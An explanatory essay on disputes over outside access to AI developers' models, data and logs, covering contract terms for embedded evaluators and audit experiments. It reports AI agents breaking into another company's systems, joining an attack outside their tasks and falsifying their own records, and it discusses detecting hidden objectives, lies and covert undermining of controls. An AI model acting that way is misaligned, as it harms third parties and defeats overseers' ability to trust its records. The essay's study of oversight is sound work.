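# Adjudicating disputes between AI developers and researchers over access to models

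## What is in dispute and who decides today

An access dispute is a disagreement over whether, how deeply or on what terms an outsider may examine an AI developer's model, data or records. Such disputes arise because the best-known developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run their strongest models on their own servers. Customers send requests and receive replies through a website or an API (a connection that lets other programs send requests). The model, the text it learned from and the records of its use stay with the company. Newspapers suing over copyright, consumer-protection agencies and researchers who test models for dangerous abilities all want to see some of that material. The developers refuse many of these requests for access and narrow others.

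Judges decide some disputes over access to AI models, regulators can force an outcome in others, and private contracts govern most of the rest. AI has no general access arbiter, meaning a person or body, independent of both sides, that decides an access dispute or recommends an outcome.

### What outsiders ask for

The most modest request is for black-box access, which lets researchers only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. This is enough for some questions. A researcher who wants to know whether a lending application discriminates unlawfully may need only inputs and results, according to *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. But the results of testing a public product also reflect its filters. To learn what the model could do for someone who got past the filters, evaluators ask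 for a "helpful-only" version, which has few safety restrictions, so that refusals do not hide its abilities.

The next kind of access is to internal signals, which the model produces as it works. These include the probability it gives each possible next word, the activations (numbers that pass between its layers), and the chain of thought (its written intermediate reasoning). Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the chain of thought can help an evaluator distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that is refusing or underperforming, and that word probabilities make measurements less noisy.

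Model weights are the numbers learned in training, and whoever holds them can run and alter the model. They are the core of white-box access, the ability to inspect a model's internal workings. An auditor with the weights can retrain the model to test how easily a thief could remove its safeguards. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an experiment in which teams searched for an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. The team with the weights and training data found it, but the team with only an API did not.

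With access to training data, researchers can check whose books the developer copied, whose personal details it collected, and whether any of the material was illegal. The best evidence of what an inspection can find comes from LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers used to train image generators. Auditors found racist material and child sexual abuse content in it, as Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) note in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a study for the Mozilla Foundation. Outsiders could not have learned this by prompting the finished models.

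Logs are stored records of what users or AI agents typed, did and received. They show what happened in a particular incident and how people use a product, which no laboratory test can reproduce. Documents and staff show what the company knew. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists board minutes, escalation threads, interviews with executives and casual conversations with employees among the possible sources.

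Most writers place a "grey-box" level between black-box and white-box access, but they disagree about what it includes. Brundage and colleagues use the term for a partial view of the model's operation, such as its chain of thought, and put logs in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, defines grey-box access as having the logs and system prompts but none of the model's internals. Two parties could sign a contract for "grey-box access" and expect different things, so a request that names the material is safer.

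### Who is asking

What a claimant can obtain depends at least as much on legal standing as on the merits of the request.

Litigants have a right to evidence through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant material. A judge can compel a developer to produce material it would not have volunteered, as a US court did when it ordered OpenAI to turn over 20 million ChatGPT logs in copyright litigation. But only the parties have this right, and it covers only what is relevant to their case, so a scientist with more general questions cannot use it.

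A regulator can use its statutory powers to demand documents and testimony instead of negotiating for them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, subpoenaed documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On October 26, 2026, it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

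Being a public body does not guarantee prompt access, though. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, wanted to test Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that ENISA got the model three months after selected partners did. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that it did so only after Brussels had negotiated for access. Another government can also block access that both the developer and the tester want. A US export order contributed to the delay by cutting ENISA off in June, while Cisco and some other early testers kept a preview version, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*.

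Researchers and auditors usually have no right to evidence and no power to demand it. They can ask for it, or they can test the public product without asking. Harrington and Vermeulen described the risks of testing without permission as they stood in 2024. Developers could suspend the accounts of people who probed their models, and few ran an adequate appeals process. US anti-hacking law was another risk. The Supreme Court narrowed that law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding in effect that misusing access one legitimately has is not hacking, but it left open whether an offender must break through a technical barrier. A researcher who tricks a model into producing forbidden text is probably only breaching the terms of service, but the remaining uncertainty is a concern for anyone without a legal department.

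### Three objections that need three tests

Developers resist giving researchers access on grounds of trade secrecy, security and user privacy. They often raise these objections together, and NTIA's report puts trade secrets and controls against misuse under one heading. The objections are better considered separately, because they protect different people and call for different safeguards.

Trade secrecy protects the developer. The federal definition, in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), covers business, scientific and technical information of any kind and in any form, on two conditions. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and it must have independent economic value, actual or potential, because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. An archived prosecutors' manual,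 the U.S. Department of Justice's *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Three*, calls the definition "very broad", and the weights of a closed model fit it easily.

A record that the model cheated on a safety test is harder to defend as a trade secret. Its release would embarrass the company and might bring lawsuits, but the statute concerns the value of keeping information from people who could exploit it. Congress made this clearer in 2016, when it replaced a reference to "the public" with one to people who can gain economically from the information's disclosure or use. Under that wording, a developer that claims trade secrecy should be able to explain what a rival would gain.

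The definition also contains no right to refuse an examination. The same section defines misappropriation as acquiring a secret by improper means, or disclosing or using it without consent in breach of certain duties. An examiner who reads a file with permission and keeps its contents confidential does neither. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors and prospective buyers on such terms. The test therefore has two steps. The first is whether the information qualifies as a secret at all, and the second is whether the developer would lose the advantage by showing it to this person under these restrictions.

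The **security** objection protects people other than the developer. Someone who steals the weights can strip out the safeguards and use the model for attacks, and no court can recall a copied file. Charnock and colleagues list lesser dangers, such as an evaluator using a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack or leaking the weak points of the filters that block dangerous requests. The objection should be judged by how likely a leak is under the proposed controls and how much damage it would do, compared with the risk the developer already runs. An honest university group with badly defended computers would still fail that test. Goyal and colleagues note that ordinary API access can be enough to reverse-engineer features of a model, extract training data or train an imitation. A company that sells such access to the public has accepted those risks, so it can fairly object only to the risk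 the new request adds.

**User privacy** protects people who take no part in the negotiation. People who tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages are not doing so for a lawsuit or a study. Developers already process the logs to catch malicious users and enforce their own rules, as Harrington and Vermeulen report, so the objection is to someone new reading them for a new purpose. It calls for a test of necessity: whether the question needs real conversations, how few would be enough, and whether identifying details can be removed first. NTIA mentions the usual precautions, including collecting less data, obscuring sensitive fields before storage, and submitting the project to an ethics board.

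Resolving one objection may not resolve the others. A confidentiality agreement may protect a business secret but do little for the user whose messages the examiner reads. Deleting names from logs helps the user but does not stop a competitor from learning how customers use the product.

### Why neither side should be the judge

Unlike the claimant, the developer knows what is in the file, so a claim of secrecy is very hard to check from outside and obviously tempting to exaggerate. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), a source with knowledge of past dealings says that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the facts needed to judge a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

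Harrington and Vermeulen found that leading developers withheld training data for competitive reasons and because of legal and reputational risk. Competition is a reasonable ground for secrecy, but legal risk is a poor one when the person asking is the copyright holder whose claim creates it. The same study found that developers, who control access to their own research programmes, could favour projects that matched internal priorities or threatened less revenue. None of this requires bad faith, because a company that sincerely believes its model is safe will also believe that further inspection wastes its engineers' time.

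Claimants have the opposite bias. They ask for everything because they bear little of the harm from a leak and an extra file can only help them. A litigant may also find that an expensive demand brings a settlement closer. Some requests are too broad simply because nobody can precisely describe a document they have never seen. More access does not always make a better audit, and Goyal and colleagues found diminishing returns in their simulated audits. Some advocates also have a professional stake. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which argues for "deep, secure access", has many contributors, including staff of METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that evaluate models for a living. They know the work better than most and may well be right, but their stake makes them an odd choice to have the final say.

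The public seems unlikely to accept either side's word. Olson (2026) argues in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that the obstacle to oversight is a lack of public trust in both the industry and the safety advocates who come from deep inside it.

### The default

The developer decides what access researchers get unless a court order or statute applies. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside access "remains dependent on developer discretion", usually under confidential contracts that the two sides draft from scratch each time. Evaluators rarely, if ever, received training data, model internals or even basic documentation of how a model was trained. The developer also decides how long evaluators have. Charnock and colleagues record that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Even after OpenAI's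 agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI kept the right to redact the only outside investigation.

Soft rules have begun to influence how developers use this discretion, but have not taken it away. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues observe that it does not spell out what that means in practice. In the United States, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and recommended legal protection for outside evaluators. Protection from lawsuits helps someone testing the public product, but does not give them access to the company's files.

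Courts, medicines regulators, export licensing offices and the EU's scheme for researchers handle similar conflicts differently. Their approaches can be compared on six questions, with the default as the baseline for each.

| Question | Answer when the developer decides |
|---|---|
| Who decides? | The developer, an interested party |
| Who must prove what? | The claimant must persuade; the developer need not justify a refusal |
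| Under what conditions does the claimant see the material? | Whatever the contract provides |
| What may the claimant publish? | What the contract allows, often after the developer's review |
| How long does it take? | As long as the developer likes, with no deadline for an answer |
| Who can appeal? | Nobody, unless the contract says otherwise |

The burden of proof probably matters most. If claimants must show that a secret file contains evidence of danger before they can see it, most requests will fail, even with a neutral judge. If the developer must instead show that a specific disclosure would cause a specific harm, vague appeals to secrecy will not be enough. Delay can matter nearly as much, since a ruling that arrives after the developer has replaced the model may still help a historian or a plaintiff but comes too late for anyone deciding whether the model was safe to release. Even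 a right of appeal can favour the developer if the material is withheld until the last appeal is over.

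## When developers set the terms for outside evaluators

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI then invited three outside researchers to examine the records, on terms it largely controlled. In November it announced longer agreements with four organisations, and within three weeks one of them publicly complained that OpenAI had reduced its access. These contracts show in unusual detail how an access dispute proceeds when no third party has a say.

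### Six days on site

Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, investigated the incident with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers their findings and the conditions they worked under. The original plan was for them to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days, and the report came out on August 26.

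OpenAI fixed the period under study, June 26 to July 13. The investigators had seven questions to answer about the agents, covering the order of events, how the agents worked together, why they joined an attack they recognised as outside their assigned tasks, and how they tampered with their own records. The scope left out earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. It also left out the company's internal investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat, so the investigators had no mandate to ask whether OpenAI had investigated properly or whether its fixes would work, which Hugging Face would probably have wanted to know first.

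OpenAI also wrote its own report, which drew partly on the investigators' work. The investigators did not see it before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. A reader who knew that independent researchers had been on site could easily assume they had vouched for both documents.

Within the agreed scope, OpenAI gave METR more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted to a shared message board, about 1,300 transcripts, and roughly $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis. METR took no payment. Three people could not read all of the material in six days, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". The agents under investigation had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, always on a small scale.

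The extra visits improved the result. After the first visit, the investigators sent OpenAI a report with questions about how it had assembled the data, and they spent part of the next visit getting answers. A further report pointed out gaps, and OpenAI responded with a more complete set of transcripts. The investigators learned only on the last visit that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was the name of an agent. If the access had ended after two days, as planned, that mistake might well have reached the public. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the work, but the investigators had no right to an extension, and a less cooperative company could have ended their access at the end of July.

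OpenAI let the investigators read more than it let them publish. They read unredacted transcripts, including each agent's raw chain of thought, and quoted more than a hundred passages of it in their private report to OpenAI. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI limited the public version to thirty such passages and removed some quantitative detail and part of one agent's name. The investigators paraphrased other passages, using curly brackets to distinguish the paraphrases from quotations.

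Paraphrasing is a sensible compromise because it keeps the gist and withholds the exact wording. But the reasoning is obscure in places, and the investigators marked passages they were unsure they had understood, so a reader who cannot see the original has to trust the investigators' interpretation. A neutral decision-maker could have asked what a rival would learn from a hundred short excerpts that it could not learn from thirty. There may be a good answer, but no outsider could require OpenAI to give it.

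OpenAI could redact any non-public information, not just excerpts. The only exception was a high-level description of the scope and terms, which OpenAI had agreed at the outset to let the investigators publish. The two sides tried to agree on wording for each redaction. As a backstop, METR stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text noted it. The statement is useful because METR could have refused to make it. If OpenAI had cut something important and blocked any description of the cut, METR would have had to change the statement, and readers would have known that something was missing, though not what.

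OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR says in a footnote that it felt pressure because it depends on good working relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from sharing information about misbehaving models. The investigators knew they might deter developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction.

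METR stands by its conclusions, and it is more candid in the footnote than most auditors would be. But the footnote describes a weakness that better drafting cannot fix. An evaluator who needs to be invited back will drop some disagreements with the developer, and readers cannot tell which ones.

### The September promises

In September 2026 the leading companies offered far more than six days. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts that their leaders called for pacing the development of the most advanced AI, with embedded evaluators as the first step. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer's premises or systems for a period. Anthropic, led by chief executive Dario Amodei, pledged to host such evaluators and give them the access of an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge on September 12.

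The Hugging Face incident had strengthened the case for working inside the companies. Until recently, outside evaluators had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, and prompting the model will not reveal them. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had a stake in the conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

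"Employee-like access" is a vague phrase to use in a contract. Employees of a large company do not all see the same files, but most can ask a colleague, read an internal discussion and follow up on something odd without negotiating a new agreement. They usually have no right to publish what they find, so a promise to treat evaluators like employees leaves open whether the public will learn anything.

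Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". The difference in wording could matter in a dispute. Amodei's phrase seems to rule out a company veto over key findings, whereas OpenAI could argue that an evaluator keeps its editorial independence even if the company removes confidential evidence from the report.

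By mid-October, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The companies worried that people working inside one company might carry its secrets to a rival. The two sides discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

Both measures address a real risk but have side effects. A company minder can stop an evaluator from copying a file, but an employee with doubts about a safety decision will probably say less with the minder in the room. The effect of the bar on working for two companies depends on whether it covers individuals or whole organisations. In the same month that OpenAI announced new work with METR, METR published its assessment of how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research. A bar on individuals would somewhat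 limit METR's flexibility in assigning staff, while a bar on organisations would force it to choose one company. Few groups have the skills to replace it at the other.

Apollo had anticipated this problem in its September principles, warning that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight. It proposed building each assessment around specific safety claims that the evaluator would try to verify or disprove. This helps in an access dispute because both sides can judge a request against the claim being tested. For example, if a company claims that its models have never tried to undermine its controls during internal use, the evaluator does not need to explain a request for records of that use.

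### Four agreements

On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced that its first embedded assessors would be METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that specialises in interpretability, the analysis of what happens inside a model). Depending on the assessment, they would get some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models from different points in training. This was a considerable change from January, when Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators rarely if ever received training data or model internals.

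| Evaluator | Subject | A notable term |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
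| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and gaming of rewards | Six weeks; no publication about internal-only models |

The four differ in how independent they are. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its first job is to help OpenAI improve its models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares this to contract work and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Its work may still make the models safer, but the public should not expect it to act as an auditor.

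Transluce published the most detailed account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. From early December, its staff would have six weeks with a handful of models, at least one used only inside OpenAI. They would see raw chains of thought, selected internal tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They could also run some of their own tests. OpenAI would pay for computing but not for the assessment. It also had to approve each person Transluce sent, screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

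Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-level access. It regards the pilot as a first step, and both sides intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027, though they have not settled the details. That prospect gives Transluce a reason to accept modest terms now, since an evaluator hoping for a bigger project could lose it by being difficult. METR described this kind of incentive in its footnote.

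OpenAI's terms allow Transluce to examine internal-only models but not to publish results about them, so its public findings will cover only released models. In the Hugging Face incident, the experiments used an unreleased internal model alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR published what it found. Under Transluce's terms, METR would have had to leave out its results on the internal model. On this point, OpenAI's terms became stricter between August and November, although the public had just learned how much trouble an internal test could cause.

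Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has unusual rules on conversations with staff. OpenAI keeps a list of approved employees. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a serious concern therefore cannot discuss it privately with the evaluators unless OpenAI has already approved the contact. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

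What employees say is also hard to publish. Under the terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can use it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the same thing independently. The rule is defensible because people misremember things in conversation, and a report on a company's safety should not depend on a casual remark. But it gives OpenAI a veto over testimony that Apollo has no documents to support. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may still report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions.

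Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees "help you find your blind spots". A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also listed protection against blind spots among the benefits of outside assessment.

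The lack of Slack access is probably the easiest of these restrictions to defend. Years of internal messages would contain personal matters and commercial plans that have no bearing on safety, and the privacy objection applies to employees as much as to users. Limiting searches to named projects and dates would address much of that concern. An arbiter could have suggested this, but the agreements didn't provide for an arbiter.

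OpenAI responded to the general criticism by saying that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Both statements could be true whether or not OpenAI kept Altman's promise. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its separate commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the September pledge. He finds that claim plausible but interprets this omission as a retreat from a much stronger commitment, though he hopes he is wrong.

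It matters a great deal to an evaluator which promise counts, because OpenAI may have done what it promised in the Accord but, by Transluce's account, has not done what Altman said it would. A contract could have settled this by stating which public commitment the parties meant to carry out and how to use that commitment to interpret unclear terms.

### The right to describe the limits

An evaluator that cannot appeal a developer's decision can still tell the public what it was unable to see. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect its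 conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them.

Transluce has gone further by committing in advance to report what it asked for and what OpenAI approved or declined. It will also document its working conditions according to a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. At present, there is usually no public record of a developer's refusals. If other evaluators do the same as Transluce, readers will be able to compare how often developers refuse requests and what they refuse.

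The right to report declined requests is easy for developers to grant and exposes no secrets. It also addresses the worst outcome, a reassuring report that omits that the evaluator never saw the relevant files. A company that expects to read "OpenAI declined our request for the monitoring records" in a published report has a reason to reconsider before declining.

The right to disclose a refusal is a weak remedy in other ways. A reader who learns that the company withheld a file still lacks the evidence and cannot judge whether the company had good reason to withhold it. The disclosure also tends to come late, because evaluators normally put it in the final report, after their time on site has ended. And the evaluator has to be willing to use the right, which brings back the problem METR described. If complaining about a refusal makes the next contract less likely, evaluators will report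 some refusals in mild language near the end of a long document.

### Apollo's complaint

In early December, ahead of the final report, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He said OpenAI was disappointed by what it saw as an attempt to influence its decisions while the two sides were still talking.

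OpenAI's announcement allows a rough test of the two positions. It listed four claims for Apollo to assess: that training had not encouraged models to subvert their developers, that strong tests did not bring out such behaviour, that models had not attempted it during internal use, and that reasoning behind it would be detectable. The work would have two stages. For the first, OpenAI promised "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints" (checkpoints are saved versions of a model), along with relevant training data, test results and monitoring records.

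Both OpenAI and Apollo can cite that text in their favor. OpenAI can point to the division into stages and to the words "selected" and "relevant", which leave the choice to whoever does the selecting. Chen's mention of "initial access" suggests that OpenAI saw the narrow scope as a starting point, and Apollo had described its access as "scoped". Apollo can reply that the announcement referred to models in the plural and to evidence from internal use, which is hard to reconcile with access to only part of a single model's training.

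If Meinke described the offer accurately, Apollo seems right to complain that OpenAI narrowed the evidence while keeping the broad question. Studying part of one model's training can't show whether models misbehaved during internal use, because training and internal use produce different records. It might be enough for the claim about training, but only for that model. METR's agreement also concentrates on a single training run, but that scope fits METR's task, which is to look for misbehaviour in that run.

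Nightingale reached a similar view. In a memo that Faisal quotes, it wrote that the access on offer was not enough to assess the claims in Apollo's remit, and that it fell short of OpenAI's announcement and even further short of Altman's pledge. Nightingale campaigns for deeper access and the contract is not public, so its verdict carries less weight than a ruling by someone who had read the contract and heard both sides. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety, which addresses its general conduct but not which records Apollo may see.

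Apollo's own conduct is also open to question. It signed even though, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), it had already said that the pilot's terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. It may have hoped that its access would grow once its staff were inside, as METR's had in August. That was a reasonable bet, but an evaluator that accepts an unclear scope is in a poor position if the developer then interprets it strictly.

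As of December 5, the talks were continuing and no settlement had been announced. Meinke's post may have strengthened Apollo's bargaining position by making it harder for the developer to refuse, but it also annoyed the people who will decide how much access Apollo gets. An evaluator who could confidentially seek a neutral decision could have made the same case without having to choose between public pressure and good relations.

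### Where a disagreement goes

The contracts provide for disagreements. OpenAI's announcement lists "Oversight and dispute resolution" among its protocols. Transluce says that under its agreement, a disagreement over access, redactions or other conditions goes first to its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. If that is insufficient, Transluce can raise its concerns with the committee directly.

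The committee has more authority than an ordinary complaints body. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says it oversees the company's safety and security decisions and can require measures to reduce risk. In making those decisions, the company is supposed to consider only its mission of benefiting humanity. The committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings, so people with the power to act will see anything alarming that OpenAI removes from the public version.

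The committee belongs to the board of the organisation whose company is refusing the request, although Transluce calls it independent. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign site, reports that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September. Directors who serve on both boards owe duties to the company as well as to the nonprofit's mission, and a damaging report could hurt the company's plans to sell shares to the public. An access arbiter has to be independent of both sides, and this committee is part of one side, though these directors may still decide fairly and company boards do sometimes overrule executives.

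The published terms also leave out much of what makes an appeal useful, including how quickly the committee must respond, whether OpenAI has to justify a refusal, and whether the committee can order it to hand over a file. If a disagreement in a six-week pilot spends a week with the contact and two more with executives, half the pilot is over before the committee hears of it. The evaluators can do other work in the meantime, but if they then win access to a large set of records, they may have no time left to study it.

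A better clause could give OpenAI three working days to answer a request in writing, require a specific reason for each refusal, and extend the pilot by however long a successful appeal took. The extension matters most, because without it a developer would benefit from delaying even when it lost the appeal. An evaluator could ask for these terms in its next contract, and they would not require a change in the law or an outside body.

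### What voluntary access can and cannot do

The best argument for leaving access to contracts is that they have worked quickly. METR and Redwood arrived at OpenAI sixteen days after the end of the period they were investigating, while the company's own inquiry was still under way, and published their report less than a month later. They read raw reasoning that OpenAI does not release. A contested legal procedure would probably not have produced the same material in that time, because a company facing an adversary has good reason to let its lawyers read each transcript first.

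Goodwill also improved the evidence. OpenAI's staff answered questions and assembled new datasets during what METR calls an unusually busy period. A court order entitles an investigator to whatever it describes, but someone who has never seen a company's systems will often request the wrong thing. The METR investigators needed OpenAI's engineers to explain how the data had been produced, and that kind of cooperation is difficult to compel.

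Voluntary access can also give the public important information that is unwelcome to the developer. METR's November report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own research raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI on its own, and NPR reports that it led some people to call for new regulation. Anthropic may have decided that credibility was worth the embarrassment, or it may not have foreseen the reaction.

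These are good reasons to keep contracts as the main route for cooperative developers, but much weaker reasons to let the developer interpret the contract. Speed and goodwill help evaluators get access, whereas the Apollo dispute concerns what a company owes them after it has announced their involvement and taken the credit. By then, the developer has an obvious temptation to withhold files, because it has already received most of the good publicity and each additional file it shares can only add to the risk of a bad finding.

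Developers could object that a right of appeal would make them less willing to invite evaluators. METR's footnote shows that evaluators take this danger seriously, and the objection is probably right about appeals that could widen the scope without limit. It is less convincing if a neutral person only interprets what the parties agreed, or decides whether a proposed redaction really protects a secret, because that person could not make OpenAI promise more than it wanted to. OpenAI might respond by promising less, but then evaluators would know the real terms before they signed, and the public would know them before praising the programme.

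OpenAI has its own reason to accept that bargain. Faisal notes that OpenAI has opposed government-led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate the most advanced models, and has offered assessments by outside organisations instead. That argument depends on people believing those organisations when they report that they saw enough. Apollo, which OpenAI chose for the job, is now saying publicly that it did not see enough.

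## How much access a question needs and how to give it safely

Whether Apollo saw enough depends on what it was trying to find out. Anyone settling an access dispute has to ask what question the claimant wants to answer and whether less revealing access would answer it nearly as well. Researchers have begun to measure how much difference extra access makes. There are also several ways to let someone examine a model or file without giving them a copy, though each requires one side to trust the other to some degree.

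### What extra access buys

In the most systematic experiments so far, Goyal and colleagues treated access, data (the number of queries or transcripts) and computing power as the three resources an auditor can have. For each audit, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied what information the probe received, how many examples it had and how large it was, and ran each combination 64 times. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the score or probabilities behind the answer. Further levels added the model's hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output.

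One audit measured unfairness as the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) with different amounts of bias, then used a probe to estimate each gap from 4 to 100 queries. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which an auditor can estimate better with more queries. A developer that withholds its model's internals from a discrimination auditor but offers many more queries is probably making a fair offer.

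Another audit tested for cheating by the developer, who sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to make the false answer look plausible. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers for this task and scored the auditor's probe by its AUROC, which is the chance that it rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. With only the model's answers, the probe stayed at about 0.50 however many queries it had and however large it was, so extra queries did not substitute for access here. On average, the raw score behind the answer added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The layer between them added almost nothing, and so did queries beyond about 100 per model. Even full access brought the average only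 to about 0.69, although that average includes probes with very little data.

The last audit tested for lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A reply counted as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise got right. Access to one hidden layer raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer.

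Goyal and colleagues conclude that the resources are partly interchangeable, and that rules should specify all the resources an audit needs instead of access alone. Developers and researchers can then negotiate over the mix. In the lie-detection test, an auditor without access to hidden layers could almost make up for it with thirty times as many transcripts. An auditor with access needed only one layer, which is far less than a copy of the weights. But how well one resource replaces another depends on the model. Using only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on a Mistral model, so a rule based on Gemma would have given the Mistral model's auditor too little.

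These results show the direction of the trade-off more reliably than its size. The first two audits used tiny classifiers with five input features and artificial data. "Computing power" meant the size of the probe, so the results don't cover the computing power METR needed at OpenAI for AI agents to read thousands of transcripts. Some figures also come from the best of the 64 runs, which an auditor with one attempt should not expect to match.

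The lie detectors also did much worse on kinds of lies they weren't trained on. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from its usual one, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More transcripts usually made the results on new kinds of lies slightly worse, and more access also made them worse for some kinds, perhaps because the probes had learned quirks of their training examples. An auditor looking for deception in a new model will rarely have labelled examples of the right kind, so in practice deep access would probably achieve a score closer to 0.67 than to 0.99.

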